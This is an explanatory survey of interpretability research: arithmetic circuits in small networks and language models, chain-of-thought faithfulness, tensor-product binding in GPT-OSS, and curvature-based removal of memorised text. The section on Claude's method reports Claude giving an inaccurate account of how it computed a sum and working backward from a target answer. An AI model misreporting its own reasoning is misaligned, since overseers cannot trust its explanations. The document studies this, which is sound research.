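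The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies on the line from 1 to 7. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 2, such as 0 and 2 or 3 and 11, lie on the same line. Every possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which MLP neurons can compute easily, and doesn't need multiplication.

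A Pizza network should fail to add numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A Clock network should not have this problem. Zhong and colleagues tested this by editing the numbers' starting vectors to leave only one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for numbers a certain distance apart, while distance made no difference to the Clock network's accuracy. The Pizza network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. In the one-circle tests, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

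Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the conclusion. They re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency formed a filled disc, the shape you get by adding pairs of points on a circle. The Clock algorithm should have produced only the rim. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

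*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both networks. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. At frequency 14 in the first network above, for example, the candidates are about 8 apart. Sets with different spacings have only one number in common, which is the answer. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers.

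Both networks could use this general method but carry out one step differently, just as two descriptions of Alpaca's price check could both be right at different levels of detail. The contrast Zhong and colleagues found after removing circles still needs an explanation. But if both networks begin by adding the two points, calling their methods entirely different algorithms overstates the difference.

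### Waves and rules of thumb

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and they also seem to use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models encode each number as a position on a straight line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with a line makes a spiral, so they call the shape a helix.

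For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324° on the circle that repeats every 10. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles for 36 and 59 are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this second circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the first circle, so an error of the same size is much less likely to change the last digit.

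To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number's position with an approximation of the right number's activation, built from the helix alone. The table compares how much this and other replacements raised the logit of the right answer at the best layer.

| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's logit |
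|---|---|
| The complete original activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The main directions in which activations vary | 6.13 |
| A polynomial curve | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. Removing the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. The helix worked less well than the main directions of variation on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably encode something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

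In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. The name is premature because that calculation is what would distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

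Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, on all four operations. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for the model to answer most problems correctly. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

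The researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. They then worked out which rules applied to individual problems and switched off neurons for those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. The effects were specific, because the researchers could tell from the numbers in a problem which neurons the model would need. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules.

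The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers, and one that responds to even numbers follows a pattern that repeats every 2, so both could get their input from the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves fitted to those inputs, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

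The two teams still disagree about whether the model has a single method. GPT-J's helix for the sum suggests that the model forms one shared intermediate result. The experiments that switched off neurons are consistent with this, because many small rules could build that result together, much as Othello-GPT seems to compute its board. But nobody has shown that the model combines the two numbers with a compact trigonometric calculation. Both teams also studied models that read a number such as 59 as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time would need extra steps, and might work more like the method taught in school.

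### Claude's method and Claude's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that computes the last digit exactly. A rough estimate is enough because if it narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

This fits both accounts of the smaller models. The estimate resembles a rule about ranges, and a circle that repeats every 10 would give the last digit. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

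When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method gives the correct sum for 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that Claude had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation.

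Claude gave that explanation after answering, so it could not have affected the answer. Models often write out their steps before answering, and those steps become part of the input for everything that follows. Even then, the steps may not show how the model reached its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research for general readers, describes a mathematics problem in which Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and then found steps that led there.

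### Does written working carry the answer?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (chain of thought, or written working), gave models short puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes to read the values of A and B at every point. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe's accuracy was only 17.9% for A and 50.5% for B. Both reached 100% while the model was writing. Results for eight other models were similar.

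They then copied in activations from a run on a different puzzle. Replacing the activations at the written steps often switched the final answer to the other puzzle's, while replacing them at the original question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the latest equation that contained the information it needed. For example, the 5 in "B = 5" depended on the "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question.

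Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation. That seems right for these puzzles, but they kept the rest of the text fixed during each intervention, so a change at the question could not alter the steps that followed. The experiment shows where the model gets a number once the steps are written, but it doesn't rule out that the question influences what the model writes in them.

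Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on school word problems. The model solved 84.6% of them when it wrote out its steps and 8.7% when told to answer directly. They then copied the activation at a single token of the written steps into the end of the direct-answer prompt. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer. These included nearly all the problems the model had got wrong when it wrote out its steps.

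That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they tried every token at about half the layers and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The average success rate for each layer was between 18% and 33%. When they replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still worked.

It's also unclear what the successful activations contained. Copying activations from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with only 13.2% for the numbers that go into a calculation. Copies from the first quarter of the working succeeded more often than copies from the last quarter, although most of the arithmetic comes later. After a successful copy from a verb or a noun, the model often wrote out its reasoning even though it was told not to. Many of the copies may therefore have prompted the model to start working through the problem, without supplying any part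 of the solution.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, similarly transferred sparse autoencoder features. The transfer made the right answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. They took the features from the end of a prompt containing worked examples, so the result mainly concerns how such a prompt prepares the model and provides little evidence about steps the model writes itself.

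### An intervention that changes the method

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a report from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that changing a written step can alter the dependence that the change is meant to measure. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. The working always had the same form, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

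Researchers changed one number in the model's written steps and checked whether the next result changed to match. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, the next sum should be 641. Across five kinds of step, the next result matched the change only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the total from the previous line, it gave the original total about half the time. The usual interpretation is that the model hardly needed many of its written steps.

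But the working contains 511 twice, so changing only one copy makes the text contradict itself. The table shows how often the next sum was consistent with the changed number, over 256 additions.

| Number changed | Next sum followed the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies were the same, the model always used the written number, even though it no longer fitted the question. When they differed, it mostly gave the original result, which it had probably calculated from the two numbers in the question. Similarly, changing one of the last two copies of the total never affected the final answer, but changing both affected it 99.2% of the time.

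To find the cause, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention weights during normal runs on other sums and forced it to use them while it read an altered step. With only the second 511 changed, the model then followed the change 73.3% of the time instead of 21.1%. When the forced weights came from runs with altered steps, it followed the change only 14.7% of the time, so freezing the attention wasn't enough to produce the increase. The model seems to detect the contradiction and shift its attention away from the changed number. Changing the activation in a middle layer instead of the text also made the model more likely to follow the new number, perhaps because it had already checked for contradictions by that point. Kudo and colleagues changed activations too, which may partly explain why they found such a strong dependence on the written steps.

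This resembles the self-repair in GPT-2, except that there the researchers had removed whole attention heads. Here, one wrong digit was enough.

When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an error, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they read. In 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the rest, it reached the right answer without first pointing out the error. Once, after the researchers had put a 500 into the working for 252 + 175, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325" and continued. A common test treats written working as unused if an error in it doesn't change the final answer. By that test, an open correction counts as evidence that the working was unused, although the model must have read the step to correct it.

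Three-digit addition is easy enough for GPT-OSS to do partly without its written working, whereas the models in the puzzle experiments apparently had no answer until they started writing. A model is more likely to rely on a written step when it can't get the result another way. In an ordinary addition, the question and the working both lead to the same number, and Kang and colleagues found signs that GPT-OSS often uses both at once. After many of their changes, it gave substantial probability to both the original result and the altered one.

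## Swapping words and roles inside GPT-OSS

To calculate 7 − 4, a network has to encode both the numbers and their order, because 4 − 7 has a different answer. Sentences raise the same problem. If a network encoded "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its place in the sentence.

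A network could distinguish "cats as subject" from "cats as object" by learning a separate, unrelated vector for each. But then it would need a vector for every combination of word and position, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue that trained networks use a method that needs fewer vectors. Paul Smolensky, a member of the team, introduced this method in 1987 as a way to design networks. The new claim is that ordinary networks learn it without being designed to.

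### Binding by multiplication

The method, called a tensor product representation, divides a sentence into fillers, such as "cats", and roles, such as "subject". Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product, written f ⊗ r, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers. The activation is then

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

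where the sum runs over all the filler-role pairs, the matrix W turns the table into a vector of the right length, and b is a fixed vector.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 0), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" works out like this:

1. cats ⊗ subject has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
2. dogs ⊗ object has rows (3, −3) and (0, 0).
3. Their sum has rows (4, −2) and (2, 2).

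For "dogs chase cats", the sum has rows (4, 2) and (2, −2), so the two sentences have different sums. Adding the word vectors alone would have given (4, 2) for both.

Taking the product of each row with (0.5, 0.5) recovers the subject, because (0.5, 0.5) has a product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first sentence gives (1, 2), which is "cats", and the second gives (3, 0), which is "dogs".

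*Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out a drawback of the method: the tables are much larger than the vectors that go into them. W can compress the tables. It also stretches and rotates the result, so no single number in the activation has to represent the subject.

### Replacing activations with an equation

McCoy and colleagues test for this structure with a method they call DISCOVER:

1. Propose the fillers and roles in each input. In the list Q M Z, for example, the letters could be the fillers and their positions the roles.
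2. Run the network and store its activations.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to those activations.
4. On new inputs, replace the activations with the equation's output, and count how often the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The fitting in step 3 doesn't use the network's answers, so it is less likely to produce a false positive than the flexible alignment maps that matched untrained networks to algorithms.

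They began with four types of small network, including transformers, and trained them to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The roles that worked best gave each letter's position counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

Wrong roles often failed. For a recurrent network that reverses lists, positions counted from the right worked nearly as well, but positions counted from the left worked poorly. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to plain addition, worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, but failed on all three other tasks. The 729 roles defined by a letter's two neighbours always did worse than the 21 defined by its position counted from both ends, so a good fit isn't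 just a matter of having more numbers to adjust.

They then examined the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list in seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the words from that vector, then gave it the equation's output instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes with either input. For longer sentences with varied grammar, positions counted from both ends fitted much better than grammatical roles, even when the small transformer had to output a grammatical analysis.

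In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the small transformer reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from the real activations and 96% from the equation's approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has an approximately symbolic structure, and that the equation supplies the same structure without the noise. They may be right, but the equation starts from a complete list of the words and their positions, so it can also restore information that the real activation has lost. A high score from the approximations therefore doesn't show that the network encoded everything in the equation.

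These results also depend on a decoder trained for the purpose, so they show what can be decoded rather than what the language model uses. To test use, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. At every token that could differ between problems, in all 25 layers, they replaced the activations with vectors computed from the equation and let the model write its answer. The equation assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones in the problem. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on all six.

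The equation has one term for each of these tokens and none for an intermediate result such as 3 × −4. It describes how GPT-OSS encodes the problem, which the model still has to solve by heuristics, trigonometry or some other method.

### Changing one word or one role

Because the equation is a sum, one part of it can be replaced:

h_new = h − W(f_old ⊗ r_old) + W(f_new ⊗ r_new).

In the example above, suppose "mice" is (0, 1). Subtracting cats ⊗ subject and adding mice ⊗ subject gives rows (3, −3) and (1, 1). Reading the subject now gives (0, 1), which is "mice", and reading the object still gives "dogs".

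McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind to GPT-OSS's real activations. When they replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8, the model's answer changed from −14 to −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4. They could also keep a word and change its role. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model responded as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

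The experiments covered 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. The table gives the rates for ten kinds of edit.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Exchange two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change how many times a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
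| Change which list the function is applied to | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

These ten averaged about 96%, so the other edits must have been less reliable. If each row is a single type, the remaining 21 averaged about 87%.

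The edits have the specific effects that the proposed structure predicts. Moving a relative clause, for instance, can require GPT-OSS to change a verb from singular to plural, and the researchers hadn't inserted the new verb form. Replacing a number is weaker evidence than changing roles. Editing only the activations at the number's own token, in every layer, worked almost as well as the full edit, and this is much like typing another number into the prompt. The role edits worked much less well when the researchers changed only the word being moved, so the information about structure must be spread over several tokens.

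A role edit might still work by changing a word's position in the sentence and not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, the edit should move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it describes "librarian". But the grammatical change differs. In one sentence the adjective moves from a phrase about the dancer to the object, and in the other from the object to a phrase about the tutor. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should work equally well on the other. The researchers also tried moves in the opposite direction.

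| Task and type of phrase | Success with the right edit | Success with the other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Present tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Passive, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Present tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

With prepositional phrases, the edits' effects clearly depended on grammar. In some tests with relative clauses, the wrong edit worked more than half the time, so GPT-OSS seems to encode a mixture of grammatical role and word order.

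### Combinations missing from the fit

A good fit doesn't prove that a network combines separate fillers and roles. With enough adjustable parameters, the equation can assign an unrelated vector to each filler-role pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". Edits would still succeed, because they only require the right vector for each pair.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting the equation. For example, the data used for fitting might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network combines fillers and roles systematically, the equation should still predict its activations when C comes third.

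They checked this reasoning on two encoders with fixed random weights. One computed tensor products, and the other gave every pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both encoders when it had seen all the pairs, but it generalized to new pairs only for the first. This control is useful, and it shows that a good fit on familiar pairs isn't enough to show that an encoder computes tensor products.

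The baseline for comparison is the accuracy the equation would have if it placed all the familiar fillers correctly and ordered the rest at random. With n unseen pairs, that is 1/n!, or 50% for two and about 17% for three. Accuracy was above this baseline for nearly all the networks, including the seven language models at their middle layers. In the examples used to tune GPT-OSS's fit, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 94% for syllogisms and 100% for the code and grammar tasks.

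Arithmetic was the exception, at 43%, which is below the baseline. So although replacing a 3 with an 8 works 97.8% of the time, there is no good evidence that GPT-OSS combines a general representation of 8 with a general representation of "second number". It might have a separate vector for each number in each position, which would be quite feasible with only 19 numbers and three positions, or the proposed roles might be slightly wrong.

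The successful results also depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy with five unseen pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. Using a penalty seems reasonable because the equation can otherwise memorise pairs, but it also makes failures harder to interpret.

The researchers withheld these pairs only from the equation, not from the network's training, so the test doesn't show that a network can handle combinations that are new to it. Earlier networks often made mistakes with new combinations, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it had appeared only as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in its training.

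### How much the equation assumes

The researchers chose the roles themselves and wrote a program for each GPT-OSS task to assign them. Roles that make unnecessary distinctions don't worsen the fit. If a network counts positions only from the left, roles that count from both ends will still fit perfectly, because the equation can give the same vector to all the roles that share a position from the left. The fit can therefore show that a set of roles is sufficient, but not which roles the network distinguishes. McCoy and colleagues say that finding this out would require removing roles until the fit failed, which they didn't do.

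They also report no comparison with an untrained language model. This comparison would be useful because attention adds up transformed copies of earlier tokens' vectors even when the weights are random. The equation might therefore fit an untrained model's activations rather well, which would mean that some of the structure comes from the architecture, not from training. An untrained model couldn't do the six tasks, but researchers could still repeat the full-stop experiments on it.

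The equation also leaves much of the activations unexplained. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted it to three language models' activations after sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained more than 60% of the variation in each model, compared with more than 90% for models designed to produce sentence vectors. Yet activation patching gave almost identical results (a correlation above 0.999) when they used the equation to predict the effect of changing a subject instead of running the model on a second sentence. The equation seems to capture the part of the activation that matters for this task, and much of the rest may serve other purposes.

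A short program could solve all six GPT-OSS tasks perfectly. Ordinary language has ambiguous sentences, idioms and words whose meanings shift with context, and it is still unknown whether a fixed list of fillers and roles would work there.

### Other accounts of binding

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a different arrangement in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their texts gave several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. The activation at each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, each numbered in the order the text introduced them. These activations formed a grid when plotted along two directions. Shifting an activation by one step along the relation direction made the model favour the answer for the next relation, while changing it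 along random directions had little or no effect.

In this account, a place in the grid works like a tag that the network adds to the city's vector, and the tag is the same for every city. In a tensor product, the effect of a role depends on the filler. Added tags are enough when each city has its own token, but they fail when a single vector holds several items, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same sum as dogs + subject + cats + object. A model could therefore use tags at individual words and something closer to a tensor product at the full stop. It is hard to distinguish the two at individual words with DISCOVER, because if every filler and role vector contains a 1, the table of products includes a copy of each vector, and W can add those copies.

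Longer texts are a harder test for any account that relies on position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models retrieve one item from a list of small groups, such as a person and a food. In a short example with pairs, the base input states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the source to the base, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what that activation encodes:

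- "Jam" if it encodes the second position in the list.
- "Ale" if it encodes the name Ann.
- "Pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

With 20 groups of three items each, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle, where they relied more on the other two methods. A combination of all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Most of the inputs in the DISCOVER experiments were much shorter, so their positional roles may be less precise in longer texts.

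A model may also encode a binding that it can use for only some purposes. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes models that store information about several entities at one token position. These models can use the stored information about earlier entities to compare them or detect conflicts, but can make only limited use of it otherwise. This fits the GPT-OSS result that replacing a word at its own token works almost as well as also changing the traces it leaves at later tokens.

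None of these representations alone explains how a model applies a rule to its fillers. Yang et al., in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose that attention heads do this in three stages. Early heads convert tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens are related, middle heads predict the next variable in the pattern, and later heads look up the token that belongs to that variable. DISCOVER doesn't test such a process, because it replaces the activations the process would produce.

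## Removing the weights used for recitation

ROME rewrites one matrix to change one fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They wanted to stop a language model from reciting its training text without giving the method a list of passages to suppress, so they deleted the parts of the weights that matter to very few texts. This stopped most of the recitation, but it also damaged some skills far more than others, hurting arithmetic badly and logic puzzles hardly at all. The researchers see these differences as a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning.

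### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Training moves a model's weights towards values that lower its loss, or prediction error. Moving the weights away from those values raises the loss, and the curvature in a given direction measures how steeply it rises. Near a minimum, a small step of size d along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cd².

Earlier researchers had measured curvature one example at a time and found that it was high for memorised ones. If a model can recite a passage only because certain weights have exactly the right values, slightly changing those weights ruins the recitation.

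A direction in the weights that is used to recite one passage has high curvature for that passage, but looks flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 texts, so its average is 2. Another direction is used only to recite one of those texts. Its curvature is 500 for that text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.5. Other memorised passages rely on other directions, so their curvatures don't add up in any single direction.

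However, a direction that matters to one text in a thousand gets a low average score whether it is used for a memorised passage or for a useful skill that few texts require, so the average can't be used to tell them apart.

### Ranking and deleting

A matrix with a million weights has a trillion curvature values, too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables for each weight matrix W:

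1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. Record the activations a that enter W, and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss would respond if that output changed.
2. Average their products to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. A shows which input directions are active most strongly, and G shows which output directions affect the loss most.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both tables. These are perpendicular axes, each with an eigenvalue for its strength. Call them vⱼ with eigenvalue μⱼ for A, and uᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ for G.
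4. Rewrite W in these axes as C = U_GᵀWU_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the weight from input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ.
5. Rank the entries by λᵢμⱼ, the approximate curvature. Keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total, set the rest to zero, and rotate back.

For example, let λ be (3, 1) and μ be (2, 1), and let C have rows (5, 2) and (1, 4). The products are 6 and 3 for the first row and 2 and 1 for the second, for a total of 12. To keep at least 60% of the total, or 7.2, the method retains the entries with products 6 and 3. The new C has rows (5, 2) and (0, 0). The method removes the 4, the second-largest weight, because it ranks entries by how much the data use their directions, not by the size of the weights.

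### What the edited model could still recite

Merullo and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They edited the two MLP matrices that produce the neuron activations in each of layers 23 to 25 (of 32), and kept 60% of the total curvature. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

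They compared K-FAC with two other edits. BalancedSubnet (BSN) uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into parts and deletes the smallest ones, without using data about what the parts do. In the table, perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Unseen quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
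|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BSN worked well on passages like those in its list but much less well on the quotations. K-FAC worked on both, although it made ordinary prediction noticeably worse. The model edited with K-FAC usually still wrote coherent text, while the one edited with BSN often just repeated the word "measure". Given the start of an Emily Dickinson poem about heaven, "is what I cannot", the original model continued with "reach!" and the apple on the tree. The K-FAC model wrote "go! The Earth—is what I know!" However, the K-FAC model still recited the preamble to the US Constitution.

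A parallel experiment on an image classifier provides some of the clearest evidence that the edit removes memorisation. The researchers had trained the classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its images, which it could learn only by memorising. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5% of these wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Indiscriminate damage to the weights would be unlikely to correct so many labels. The classifier's accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

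Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorised text. When they varied where the prompt began, the average recited stretch doubled from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They also expect that further training could bring memorised passages back. As with unlearning, recitation can drop while other traces of memorisation remain. In a small test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), the editing method MEMIT cut recall to roughly a ten-thousandth of the base model's, but a probe could still detect the memorisation exactly as well as before.

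### The order in which skills failed

The edited OLMo model also took a range of standard tests. The table gives its scores as a percentage of the original model's.

| Task | Score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

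One of the mathematics problems is to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same working, with 80 sheep in Charleston, 160 in Toulouse and a total of 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct answer, 260, but the edited model made an error in the final addition and gave 220.

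The activations fit this ordering. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of input acted on the low-curvature half of the components. Memorised text acted on it about 1.6 times as strongly as questions with a supporting fact did, and the effect of arithmetic was closer to that of memorised text. They infer that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised, narrowly used weights, and logic on widely shared ones.

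### Recall and reasoning, or fragile and robust?

The comparison with BSN counts against another explanation, that arithmetic is fragile and any damage to a model would hurt it first. BSN raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC, but the model kept 90% of its original score on GSM8K, the set of word problems that includes the sheep problem, compared with 66% after K-FAC. Similar perplexity is imperfect evidence of equal damage, because the model's ranking of likely next tokens stayed closer to the original after BSN. A better control would delete the same number of components at random from the same layers.

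The format of the tests doesn't explain the loss of arithmetic either. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. After the edit, the model's scores were 68% of their original level in mathematics and 74% in chemistry, but 101% in computer science.

The evidence on factual recall is less consistent. On MMLU-Pro, the psychology score rose slightly and the history score fell only to 95% of its original value, although both subjects depend heavily on facts. OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 80.4% to 80.0% when the model had to answer without the supporting fact. The large losses came on tests where the model had to produce the answer itself, much as when researchers deleted J-space content in Claude.

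TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer whether or not it receives the relevant article, which helps to separate a loss of recall from trouble composing answers. The edited model retained 95% of its score with the article and 83% without it. So the edit damaged recall from the weights, but much of that damage may not show up on multiple-choice questions.

The weakest part of the claim is that reasoning survives. The original model did so poorly on some of the logic tests that the edit could hardly have lowered its scores. It scored 34.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 33%, and both versions scored zero on closing brackets. The score on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2% after the edit, but the paper's example of this improvement contains faulty reasoning. The task is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. The edited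 model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. It got the right answer only because it joined this to the last part with "and", where the original model had used "or".

The biggest fall among the 27 tasks in that collection was in counting objects, from 62.4% to 39.6%, even though counting the items in a list requires no fact from the training text. The score for following directions to see whether they lead back to the start also fell, from 70.8% to 62.4%. Both tasks require the model to keep exact track of numbers, so the scores fit a division between numerical precision and everything else about as well as they fit one between recall and reasoning.

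The edit also harmed recall of some facts more than others. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The researchers ranked the facts roughly by how often their subjects and objects appear together in training text, and accuracy fell much more on the rarer ones. This is what one would expect if the edit removes anything that only a few texts use, whether that is a memorised passage, an obscure fact or an exact method for adding.

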